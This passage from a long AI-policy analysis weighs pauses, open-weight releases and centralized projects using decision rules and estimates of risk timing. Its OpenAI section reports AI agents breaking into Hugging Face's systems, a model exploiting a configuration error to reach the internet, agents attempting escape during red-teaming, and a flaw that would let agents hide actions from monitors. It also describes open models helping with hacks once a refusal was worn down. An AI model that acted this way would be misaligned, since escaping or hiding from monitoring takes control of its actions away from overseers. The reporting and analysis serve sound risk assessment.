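The analyst also cannot treat a disputed definition as an error in another one, because the difference between extinction and curtailed potential can't be measured in points as an error in a score can. The definitions have to stay in separate columns, and each can have its own requirement, since Ben-Haim allows an analyst to combine several. Those requirements can matter as much as the errors. If a government needs at least 30 in every column, the time-limited pause is more robust than the single project, by 1.67 to 1.0. If it raises the requirement for extinction alone to 50, the pause's robustness falls to 0.75 while the single project's stays at 1.0, and the preference reverses again.

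## What the rules recommend for pauses

The worked example used invented scores for its pauses. Published work on real proposals includes arguments about whether a pause would help or harm and some calculations of how long to wait, but no reliable numbers to replace those scores.

What the rules recommend depends largely on who stops and for how long. One developer could stop alone. Governments could agree on a time-limited international pause, like the one in the worked example, or on an indefinite halt that lasts until they judge that certain conditions hold, perhaps for decades.

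### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) contains the most detailed calculation of how long to wait. Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) might cure most of what kills them, including aging, if it shared human goals. He compares launching a superintelligence to a heart patient having a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill the patient if they wait long enough.

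His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x is below about 97%. The 97% limit assumes that superintelligence cures aging. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

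Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, so Bostrom's next model looks for the best launch date. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of launching today and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Someone alive today can then expect to live this many more years if the launch happens at time t:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

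The first part counts the years before the launch. The second counts the years after it, for people who survive both the wait and the launch. E(t) is highest when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, this comes to about 19%. People should wait if the risk is higher than that and launch at once if it is lower. The best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* vary widely with the assumptions:

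| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow progress in reducing risk gives people little reason to wait, and fast progress soon removes most of the risk, so the longest waits come at intermediate rates. Bostrom then adds a 3% yearly discount on future life, a doubling in the quality of life after launch, and some aversion to risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the wait becomes 1.1 years for a starting risk of 20% and 8.4 years for 50%.

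Bostrom doubts that safety research will progress at a steady rate, because researchers with the finished system can test it directly and use it in their work. In his illustrative scenarios, safety work cuts the risk by 5% or 10% a year before AGI exists, then at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years afterwards and 25% for the year after that, before slowing again. On these figures, the first 16 months with the finished system would remove 48% of the risk. A five-year pause before AGI would remove 23% at the 5% rate.

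This is why Bostrom favors moving quickly towards AGI and pausing just before full deployment. If AGI is five years away, safety work progresses at the 5% rate until then, and the starting risk is 20%, the best pause lasts about nine months. Someone who could also speed up development should aim to launch 3.7 years earlier than would otherwise happen. When he adds safety tests to this scenario and assumes the starting risk is unknown, the average wait rises from 1.3 to 3.2 years and the average risk at launch falls from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other scenarios, clean test results shorten the wait. His best policy is therefore a rule for responding to test results, much like the adaptive strategies of robust decision making.

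### How the choice of standard changes the answer

Bostrom counts a death from old age as a loss of the same kind as a death caused by AI, so by his standard every year of delay does great harm. This standard is separate from the three definitions of catastrophe. Someone who counts only extinction would not object to delay on those grounds, because humanity survives even as individuals die. For that person, the risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first.

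The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) balances those two dangers. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is h, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to h ÷ (h + r). Suppose h is 0.1%, an illustrative figure, and safety work again cuts the risk by 10% a year. People should then launch at a risk of 0.9% instead of 19%, which means waiting 29 years instead of eight months if the risk starts at 20%. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he expected selfish actors who value their own survival to accept a higher risk.

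The difference is just as large for permanent disempowerment. Bostrom's risk figure covers only human extinction. He notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and that on his assumptions the tolerable chance of building one could plausibly be as high as 100%. A future in which AI systems rule and people live long, pleasant lives would count as a success in his model but a catastrophe for Kulveit and colleagues. If the harm is measured as curtailed potential, a delay of a few decades hardly matters in a future that could last millions of years, but a permanent delay could lose nearly all of that potential.

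An analyst could add the lives of people alive today as another column. An indefinite halt might do worst in that column, since most of them could die of ordinary causes before it ended. But even by that standard, the case for keeping waits short is weaker than the table suggests. The model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people who will die in the next few years are already old, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model assumes. With a death rate of 0.8%, the eight-month wait becomes nearly 11 years. That is a slight overestimate, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

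Average life expectancy also leaves out things most people care about. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simplest model favors a launch certain to kill 90% of people if the rest live for 1,400 years, because 0.1 × 1,400 is more than 40, though few people would accept such a launch. Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

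### The case for stopping now

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, want governments to stop much earlier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt led by the United States and China. They report that many experts put the chance of AI causing extinction at around 10%, and consider even that unacceptable.

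The proposed agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a little less than some well-known models of 2025 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. People could still use existing systems, and developers could build specialized ones such as self-driving cars.

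The agreement would also ban some research, because better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would need fewer than 10²² after a little over four years. Anyone could then train it without approval, and eventually an ordinary computer might be enough.

Scher and colleagues reject waiting for a later pause because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous. Once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, and chips spread to more places and become harder to track in the meantime. Other supporters of an early pause argue that governments can't stop an industry overnight, and that a first pause would leave inspectors and procedures in place for the next. Bostrom thinks an early pause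 might instead make a later one harder, because people who saw no benefit from the first would be less willing to stop when it mattered.

The dispute is partly about whether a nearly finished system would help safety researchers or endanger everyone. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study such a system. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGI systems would be controllable enough to help, or capable enough to solve the problem quickly. Without that burst of progress, the argument for a late pause is much weaker.

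They also disagree about how long a pause should last. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they designed an agreement that could last for decades. It would end when the danger had passed. Possible conditions for ending it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to build it.

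### How a pause could become permanent

None of those conditions has a deadline, and a few determined skeptics could prevent a consensus indefinitely. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments may want to add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Each added condition would give opponents of AI another reason to keep the ban.

A pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares launching to getting into cold water, which a swimmer can always put off for another minute. If leaders are usually neither very old nor very ill, each generation of them may prefer to leave the risk to the next. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but not if a single international body had wide discretion over timing. The proposed agreement would create such a body, a council with only the United States and China as initial members.

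Only some past moratoriums have ended. Biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them within a few years under new guidelines. The US government paused funding for some research on dangerous viruses in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017. But a three-month moratorium on Germany's oldest nuclear reactors in 2011 led to a phase-out that closed the country's last reactors in 2023, and many countries have kept their bans on human cloning. These cases are too few and too different to give a probability that an AI pause would end. They fit Bostrom's suggestion that a pause is more likely to end if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a political movement has made the technology seem shameful.

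Under curtailed potential, even a small chance of permanence can outweigh a large gain in safety. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of ruining the future and a pause would halve that risk, raising the chance of avoiding ruin from 90% to 95%. If a permanent ban would lose nearly all of humanity's potential, the pause is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below 5.3%, because 0.95 × (1 − 0.053) is about 0.90. If a world without advanced AI could still achieve half of what was possible, the limit is 10.5%. Someone who starts from a 50% chance of ruin could accept up to a 33% chance of a permanent ban, even if the ban would lose nearly all potential, because halving the risk would raise the chance of avoiding ruin from 50% to 75%.

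Making a halt last also conflicts with preventing it from lasting too long. Schmied expects factions that want growth to win in the end, and the same factions would have strong reasons to cheat during a halt. Critics of a long halt argue that as training became cheaper, only something close to a worldwide police state could stop them from cheating. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think the present course is worse because it would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence. They hope a ban on research would remove the need to monitor ordinary computers, though governments would then have to monitor thousands or tens of thousands of researchers.

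### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

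When OpenAI described these measures on August 18, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The company used the time to isolate its test environments and expand its monitoring. It estimated that the expanded monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Safety and alignment research had priority in moving to the new environments.

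In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research later reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

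These events show that a leading developer can stop part of its work, repair specific faults and start again. OpenAI paused twice in a few months, which is slight evidence that a first pause makes the next one easier, though both pauses followed security failures at the same company. The incidents also count against the assumption in Bostrom's timing model that all the danger from AI comes at launch, because both AI models caused trouble during testing or research. A developer that hurried to AGI and then paused before deployment would already have the dangerous system in its laboratory.

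The pauses are much weaker evidence about long pauses. OpenAI chose what to stop and when to resume, and it had strong commercial reasons to resume quickly. A government enforcing a popular ban would have different incentives. Nobody had to check whether a rival state was cheating, and a few weeks gave rivals little time to overtake OpenAI or stockpile chips. Securing a test environment is also easier to finish than alignment research, so the speed of the repairs doesn't show how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe.

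### The likely sign of each pause

The table compares each kind of pause with continuing as now.

| | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Curtailed potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | Disputed, and probably small: more precautions, but a less careful rival might take the lead | Unknown: depends on who gains from the delay | Disputed, and probably small: mostly follows the effect on extinction |
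| Time-limited international pause | Disputed, but probably positive: more safety research, unless hidden projects or stockpiled chips cancel the gain | Disputed: time to build safeguards, but more power for the state | Disputed: positive if it ends, possibly negative if it may not |
| Indefinite halt | Clearly positive for some decades if it holds; disputed whether it would hold | Disputed: prevents control of superintelligence by a few people, but may require intrusive enforcement | Clearly negative if permanent; disputed if governments might lift it |

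The lone pause looks better in Bostrom's analysis than in the worked example, where it scored 5 points below continuing as now under every definition. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who leads now and that any lead is only a few months. According to Scher and colleagues, even a pause by the whole United States might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

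An international pause could lower the risk of extinction most if it came late and covered research as well as training. Otherwise, chips and algorithms could keep improving, and developers might make a sudden, dangerous leap when the pause ended. An exemption for national security could move AI work into military programs with less public oversight, which would be bad whether the concern is extinction or permanent disempowerment. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between only the United States and China would fail in a couple of years, when the next closest country caught up.

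An indefinite halt would lower the overall risk of extinction only for a limited time, because a world without superintelligence would still face engineered diseases, nuclear war and other dangers. If these carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the risk would reach about 10% after a century, which is as high as many experts put the risk from AI.

### Applying the rules to the signs

The dominance test gives a useful answer only for very short pauses. If the leading developer pauses for less time than its lead and uses that time to fix real faults, pausing should be at least as safe as continuing under every definition, and safer under at least one. OpenAI's pauses may have met that condition, provided that OpenAI was far enough ahead, or the pauses were short enough, that no less-careful rival gained from them. A longer pause by one developer alone could fail the test.

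A time-limited international pause would dominate continuing as now if it reduced the risk of extinction, ended on time and left no new apparatus that a small group could use to seize power. Nobody can be sure in advance that any of these empirical conditions will hold. An indefinite halt can't dominate continuing as now as long as a permanent ban remains a serious possibility.

Maximin favors the indefinite halt if the analyst takes the gravest warnings seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. If they are right, extinction is the worst case for continuing as now and for a lone pause. It is also the worst case for a five-year international pause if safety research needs decades. The worst case for a halt that holds is a permanent ban enforced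 by a worldwide dictatorship, which most people would probably consider less bad than near-certain extinction.

That verdict assumes the halt would hold. If a secret project could build superintelligence anyway, the halt would have the same worst case as the other options, and maximin would give almost no reason to prefer it. Someone who thought a permanent dictatorship was worse than extinction would reject the halt.

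To apply minimax regret, the analyst needs to know how far each option could fall short of the best one. The cases below assume that a pause with an end date would finish on time and that an open-ended one might not.

| | A few years of safety work would remove most of the danger | Safety takes decades | AI was safe enough already, and an open-ended halt never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | Large | Large | None |
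| One developer alone | Large | Large | Small |
| Time-limited international pause | Small | Large | Small |
| Indefinite halt | Small, if governments then lift it | Small | Large |

Minimax regret favors the time-limited pause only if the analyst can rule out the middle case. A few years would then have to be enough to remove most of the danger, as might happen if Bostrom's burst of progress were real and the pause came late enough to use it. If safety could take decades, every option has a large regret in at least one case. The choice then depends on how the analyst weighs a greater risk of extinction against lost potential, which cannot be decided from the signs alone. If pauses with end dates tended to become permanent, the time-limited pause would lose its advantage over the halt.

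With satisficing, the result depends heavily on how much extinction risk people will accept. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction, so a limit of 1% would be generous by comparison. If a late pause starts from a risk of 10% and safety work follows Bostrom's slower set of rates, the risk falls to 5.2% after 16 months and 4.0% after a little over six years. Safety work then cuts the remaining risk by only 2% a year, so reaching 1% would take nearly 70 more years.

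On those rates, no short pause meets the 1% limit. A halt of about 75 years would, but it would also have to pass under the other two definitions, permanent disempowerment and curtailed potential, which requires governments to remain accountable and to lift the halt at the end. If safety work instead halved the risk every year, a time-limited pause could reach 1% in 3.3 years and might pass under all three definitions. A higher limit would have a similar effect, since even on Bostrom's slower rates the risk would fall to 5% after a little over two years.

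## What the rules recommend for open weights

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, unlike a pause, which governments can end. A company that keeps the weights private lets people use the model only through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Once the company publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can download a copy, run it in private and change it.

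Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users who have the weights can undo that training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that retraining a model on new data takes little money or effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken its safeguards by accident. Licenses offer little protection. Meta's license forbade military use, yet people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

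A developer that withholds its weights can still publish them later, but it cannot reverse publication. A table of scores omits this difference unless the analyst includes it in the scores.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The effect of a release depends on what people can already download. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared models on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is also 8 points, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, so a lag in months is only a rough guide to a difference in ability.

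In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of open and closed models. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. For most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models.

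Newer figures, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, do not show the gap continuing to close.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
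| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ, so the table does not show that the gap is growing either. The real gap may be larger than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But people who run private tests often access open models through outside services, which may make the models perform worse and exaggerate the gap.

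On these estimates, if a leading developer released the weights of its best model, the public would get that model's abilities perhaps four to eight months earlier than otherwise. A worldwide agreement to stop releasing such models would have a much larger effect, because it would also prevent the release of comparable models a few months later.

### The open letter of July 2026

On July 24, 2026, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter asking US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, and that news of the Trump administration reviving a push to ban Chinese models had emerged four days before the letter. By August 3, more than 270 organizations had signed, according to the letter on Microsoft's *Open Weights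 and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google were among them, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban because they think open models help defenders, let outsiders find faults and keep a few companies from controlling the technology.

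Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that his company had never asked for a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and accepts that the tests would have to be global to work. The investor David Sacks calls this "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licenses. He objects in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that models would be delayed awaiting approval and that China would not adopt the same constraints.

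Both sides have money at stake. Many signatories stand to gain from cheap models because they sell chips, cloud services or software, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

### Misuse and the risk of extinction

Publishing weights makes misuse easier. The open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but it complied after AISI repeated the request a few times. British and American testers found that Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, helped with attacks without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Epoch AI used an open model to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received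 the fixes.

These are serious crimes or tools for committing them, but they fall far short of extinction. An engineered pandemic is a more plausible route to extinction. Özcan and colleagues compare two expert reports on AI and biological weapons. According to both, the systems of the time could not produce such a weapon without a lot of human expertise, but RAND warned in its report that the most advanced language models were approaching expert level in biology. Amodei fears that attackers will have the advantage in this field, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas defenses would take years to build. He presents this as an unproven concern that needs testing.

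The best evidence on the other side comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted with him in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. One successful defense doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and it provides little evidence about biology.

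Open weights also help safety researchers who need to look inside a model, but a developer can give selected researchers that access without publishing the weights, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026). He also notes that open models cannot have a kill switch. A government could order a company to turn off a dangerous closed model, but it could not find every downloaded copy of an open one.

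The sign of the overall effect under extinction is therefore disputed. The effect is probably negative for any model that could help an amateur make a pandemic weapon, and probably close to zero for a model no more capable than those already public.

### Access as a check on power

The case for open weights is strongest in the scenario of permanent disempowerment. If only three or four companies control advanced AI, a government or a faction inside one of them has few people to defeat. No provider can alter or withdraw a copy of an open model that someone else already holds. The signatories argue that open models spread the gains of AI more widely and avoid a few single points of failure. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* describes open models as protection against governments that might interfere with access to information. Canada's 2026 AI strategy also presents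 open-source AI as an alternative to depending on a few proprietary systems, according to The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026).

But publishing the weights does not give people the computers to run them. A group with a million chips could run far more copies than opponents with fewer chips, even if everyone had the same model. Amodei adds that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret for its army and security police, and publishing other models would not prevent that. Cheap open models might also speed up the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because more employers could afford to replace workers.

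Mowshowitz argues that publishing model weights could lead to more central control. If dangerous models were on everyone's computers, governments might see mass surveillance as the only way to prevent disasters, and people would then be less free than if nobody had published the models. The argument depends on how dangerous open models become, and it is more convincing for pandemic weapons than for the hacking tools of 2026.

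The sign of the effect is disputed here too. Supporters can show that open models reduce customers' dependence on a few suppliers, but this doesn't show that open models would stop a seizure of power. The worked example scores open weights 45 points higher than continuing as now, which reflects the optimistic view.

### Cheaper AI and the long-term future

Open models are already useful and cheap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success. In AISI's network attack, one run cost about $85 with either of the closed models AISI compared, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

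Nobody has measured the economic effects of open models well. Özcan and colleagues found few studies and rely on related estimates, such as one that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output in the long run. The comparison is loose because programmers can read and repair open-source code line by line but cannot do the same with a model's billions of weights.

Even a large economic gain might do little for humanity's long-term potential if it led only to MacAskill's common-sense utopia. Open weights would help more if they let many groups shape the future instead of a few. They would do harm if so many people held the technology that a later agreement to slow down became impossible. The worked example puts open weights 15 points below continuing as now under curtailed potential, but the evidence doesn't support that figure or even establish its sign. The exception is a release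 that caused extinction or permanent disempowerment, which would usually curtail potential as well.

### Three policies for releasing weights

Under unrestricted release, developers publish their strongest models. Under no release at the frontier, no developer anywhere publishes a model close to the most advanced, though older models stay public. Özcan and colleagues propose a third option, tiered release, in which developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe.

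AI safety institutes would develop the risk thresholds and the tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer might then present a safety case, which sets out precise claims about a model, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. What happens next depends on the result:

- Most models would stay below the thresholds, and developers could publish them freely.
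- If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank vets people who want its medical data.
- Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they use the model without receiving its weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

Özcan and colleagues also want developers to build safeguards into the weights. Developers could make refusals harder to remove, encrypt parts of the model or erase dangerous knowledge from it. These techniques are all at an early stage, so for now the policy depends mainly on controlling who gets a copy.

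Tiered release becomes unrestricted release if the institutes set the thresholds very high, and no release at the frontier if they set them very low. DeepSeek has announced a rule of this type for its own models. According to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, it may stop publishing weights at or beyond the frontier in a risk area unless its analysis ends with a documented safety margin. The risk areas are cybercrime, chemical or biological harm, manipulation and loss of human control, and DeepSeek sets the limits mainly by expert judgement. Few companies publish enough to show whether they follow such a rule. In a count cited by the same report, only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies came with published safety results.

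### Applying the rules

Dominance settles the easiest cases. If a model is no more capable than those already public, releasing it adds almost no danger and gives people one more supplier. Amodei and the signatories would both allow that release. They disagree about frontier models, for which none of the three policies is best under every definition.

To apply the other rules, we can keep the worked example's open-weights scores for unrestricted release. Suppose that no release at the frontier scores 50, 40 and 70. The 50 is well above the 25 for continuing as now because this policy would stop developers from publishing models only months behind the frontier, as they currently do. Suppose also that tiered release scores halfway between unrestricted release and no release. Regrets are calculated among these three policies only.

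| Policy | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Curtailed potential | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | 20 | 90 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Tiered release | 35 | 65 | 65 | 35 | 25 |
| No release at the frontier | 50 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 50 |

Maximin picks no release at the frontier, and minimax regret picks tiered release. Under strict satisficing, both policies pass with a mark of 35, but raising the mark to 40 rules out every policy except no release. Counting passes at a mark of 60 gives unrestricted and tiered release two each. With equal weights, unrestricted release scores highest at 56.7, followed by tiered release at 55 and no release at 53.3.

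### Whether tiered release wins on its merits

In this table, tiered release has done nothing to earn its victory under minimax regret. Its scores are plain averages, so a government that tossed a coin between the other two policies would expect exactly the same scores. If *q* is the share of unrestricted release in such a blend,

largest regret = the larger of 30*q* and 50(1 − *q*)

Every blend with *q* above 0.4 and below 1 has a largest regret under 30, which is lower than that of either original policy. The best blend, at *q* = 5/8, has a largest regret of 18.75. More generally, if two policies each beat the other in some scenario and their largest regrets are *A* and *B*, some blend of them has a largest regret of *AB* ÷ (*A* + *B*), which is always smaller than both *A* and *B*.

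Minimax regret can choose a middle option even when it is badly designed. If bureaucracy lowered every score for tiered release by 3 points, to 32, 62 and 62, its largest regret would be 28 and minimax regret would still choose it. Yet the coin toss would be better under all three definitions, and no set of weights would make tiered release the best choice.

A fairer test is whether any blend of the two extremes matches or beats tiered release under every definition. If none does, tiered release beats both extremes under at least some weights. Suppose a few models carry most of the danger while the rest provide most of the benefits, so that tiered release scores 45, 75 and 70. A blend could match the 45 only if unrestricted release made up at most a sixth of it, and the 75 only if unrestricted release made up at least 70%, so no blend could match both. Tiered release would then deserve its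 win under maximin, minimax regret and equal weights.

The assumption behind those scores is plausible for extinction, because the danger probably comes from a few abilities, such as designing viruses, that most users never need. It is less plausible for permanent disempowerment. The institutes would hold back the most powerful models, which are the ones people would most need as a check on whoever controlled the frontier. The officials who approved researchers would also gain some power.

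A restricted release can also leak, since a single approved researcher could make it unrestricted by sharing a copy. Mowshowitz cites Meta's first Llama model, which Meta let selected people download, as the mistake to avoid. Sandboxes are less prone to leaks, but they do little to spread power because the developer stays in control.

### If rivals release comparable weights anyway

The scores above are for policies applied worldwide, but a single country or company controls much less than that. If its rivals publish equally capable models, both would-be attackers and people who want an alternative to the leading companies can use those instead.

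Suppose that only a share *s* of the difference between the policies remains once rivals have acted. The largest regrets become 30*s* for unrestricted release, 25*s* for tiered release and 50*s* for no release. Tiered release still has the smallest, but its lead over unrestricted release is only 5*s*, so the burden of running it can change the result. If that burden again lowers its score by 3 points under every definition, its largest regret is 25*s* + 3, and minimax regret favors unrestricted release whenever *s* is below 0.6. If rivals' releases pull the scores towards those of unrestricted release, maximin still favors no release whenever *s* is above 0, unless withholding the weights has drawbacks of its own.

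A government that does not know what its rivals will do can split each definition into two columns, one where they hold back and one where they release. Under minimax regret, tiered release is again the best choice, even with the 3-point penalty. The largest regrets are all in the columns where rivals hold back, because the government's decision makes more difference there. Someone who was nearly sure that rivals would release might find this a poor reason to accept the penalty for tiers.

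Rivals are less certain to release their weights than they seemed in mid-2026. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi Jinping had encouraged open source in a July speech but also called for security and control, and concluded that China had not decided how to balance these goals. Ding and Anderson report that by November, Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model, while Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their models' hacking abilities before release. The Chinese government had also proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. This restraint mainly concerns hacking, and developers may not extend it to biology.

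Withholding weights can be worthwhile even if rivals catch up, because it keeps open models months behind the best closed ones. AISI describes this lag as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Four to seven months is long enough to fix a lot of software, but much too short to prepare for an engineered virus if, as Amodei expects, the defenses would take several years.

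## What the rules recommend for a single centralized project

A government worried about what competing developers will do could try to merge them into a single project. The worked example treats this as one option, but much depends on which governments are in charge.

- **National project:** One government, most likely that of the United States, brings its country's AI development under its own control.
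- **Allied project:** A group of friendly countries shares control.
- **International project:** Rivals such as the United States and China build advanced AI together, perhaps under the United Nations.

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in early 2026 that it might be better if a government built AGI, but according to SoylentNews he did not think this very likely on the current course. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that the government should take over the companies, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government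 Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against this.

So far, the Trump administration has chosen to supervise separate companies. In October 2026 it set up a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on the risks of AI. The force will consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The force's head, Jay Clayton, wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization usually begins with smaller steps, such as public shareholdings and control over computing power. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, though this would not end competition between developers.

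### How a merger might prevent extinction

Developers who fear a competitor will overtake them have less time for safety work and less freedom to stop when something looks wrong. A merger would remove some of that pressure, but Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons to expect the safety gain to be smaller than it first appears. Teams inside one project could still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have incentives to expose each other's faults and to publish research that makes them look responsible.

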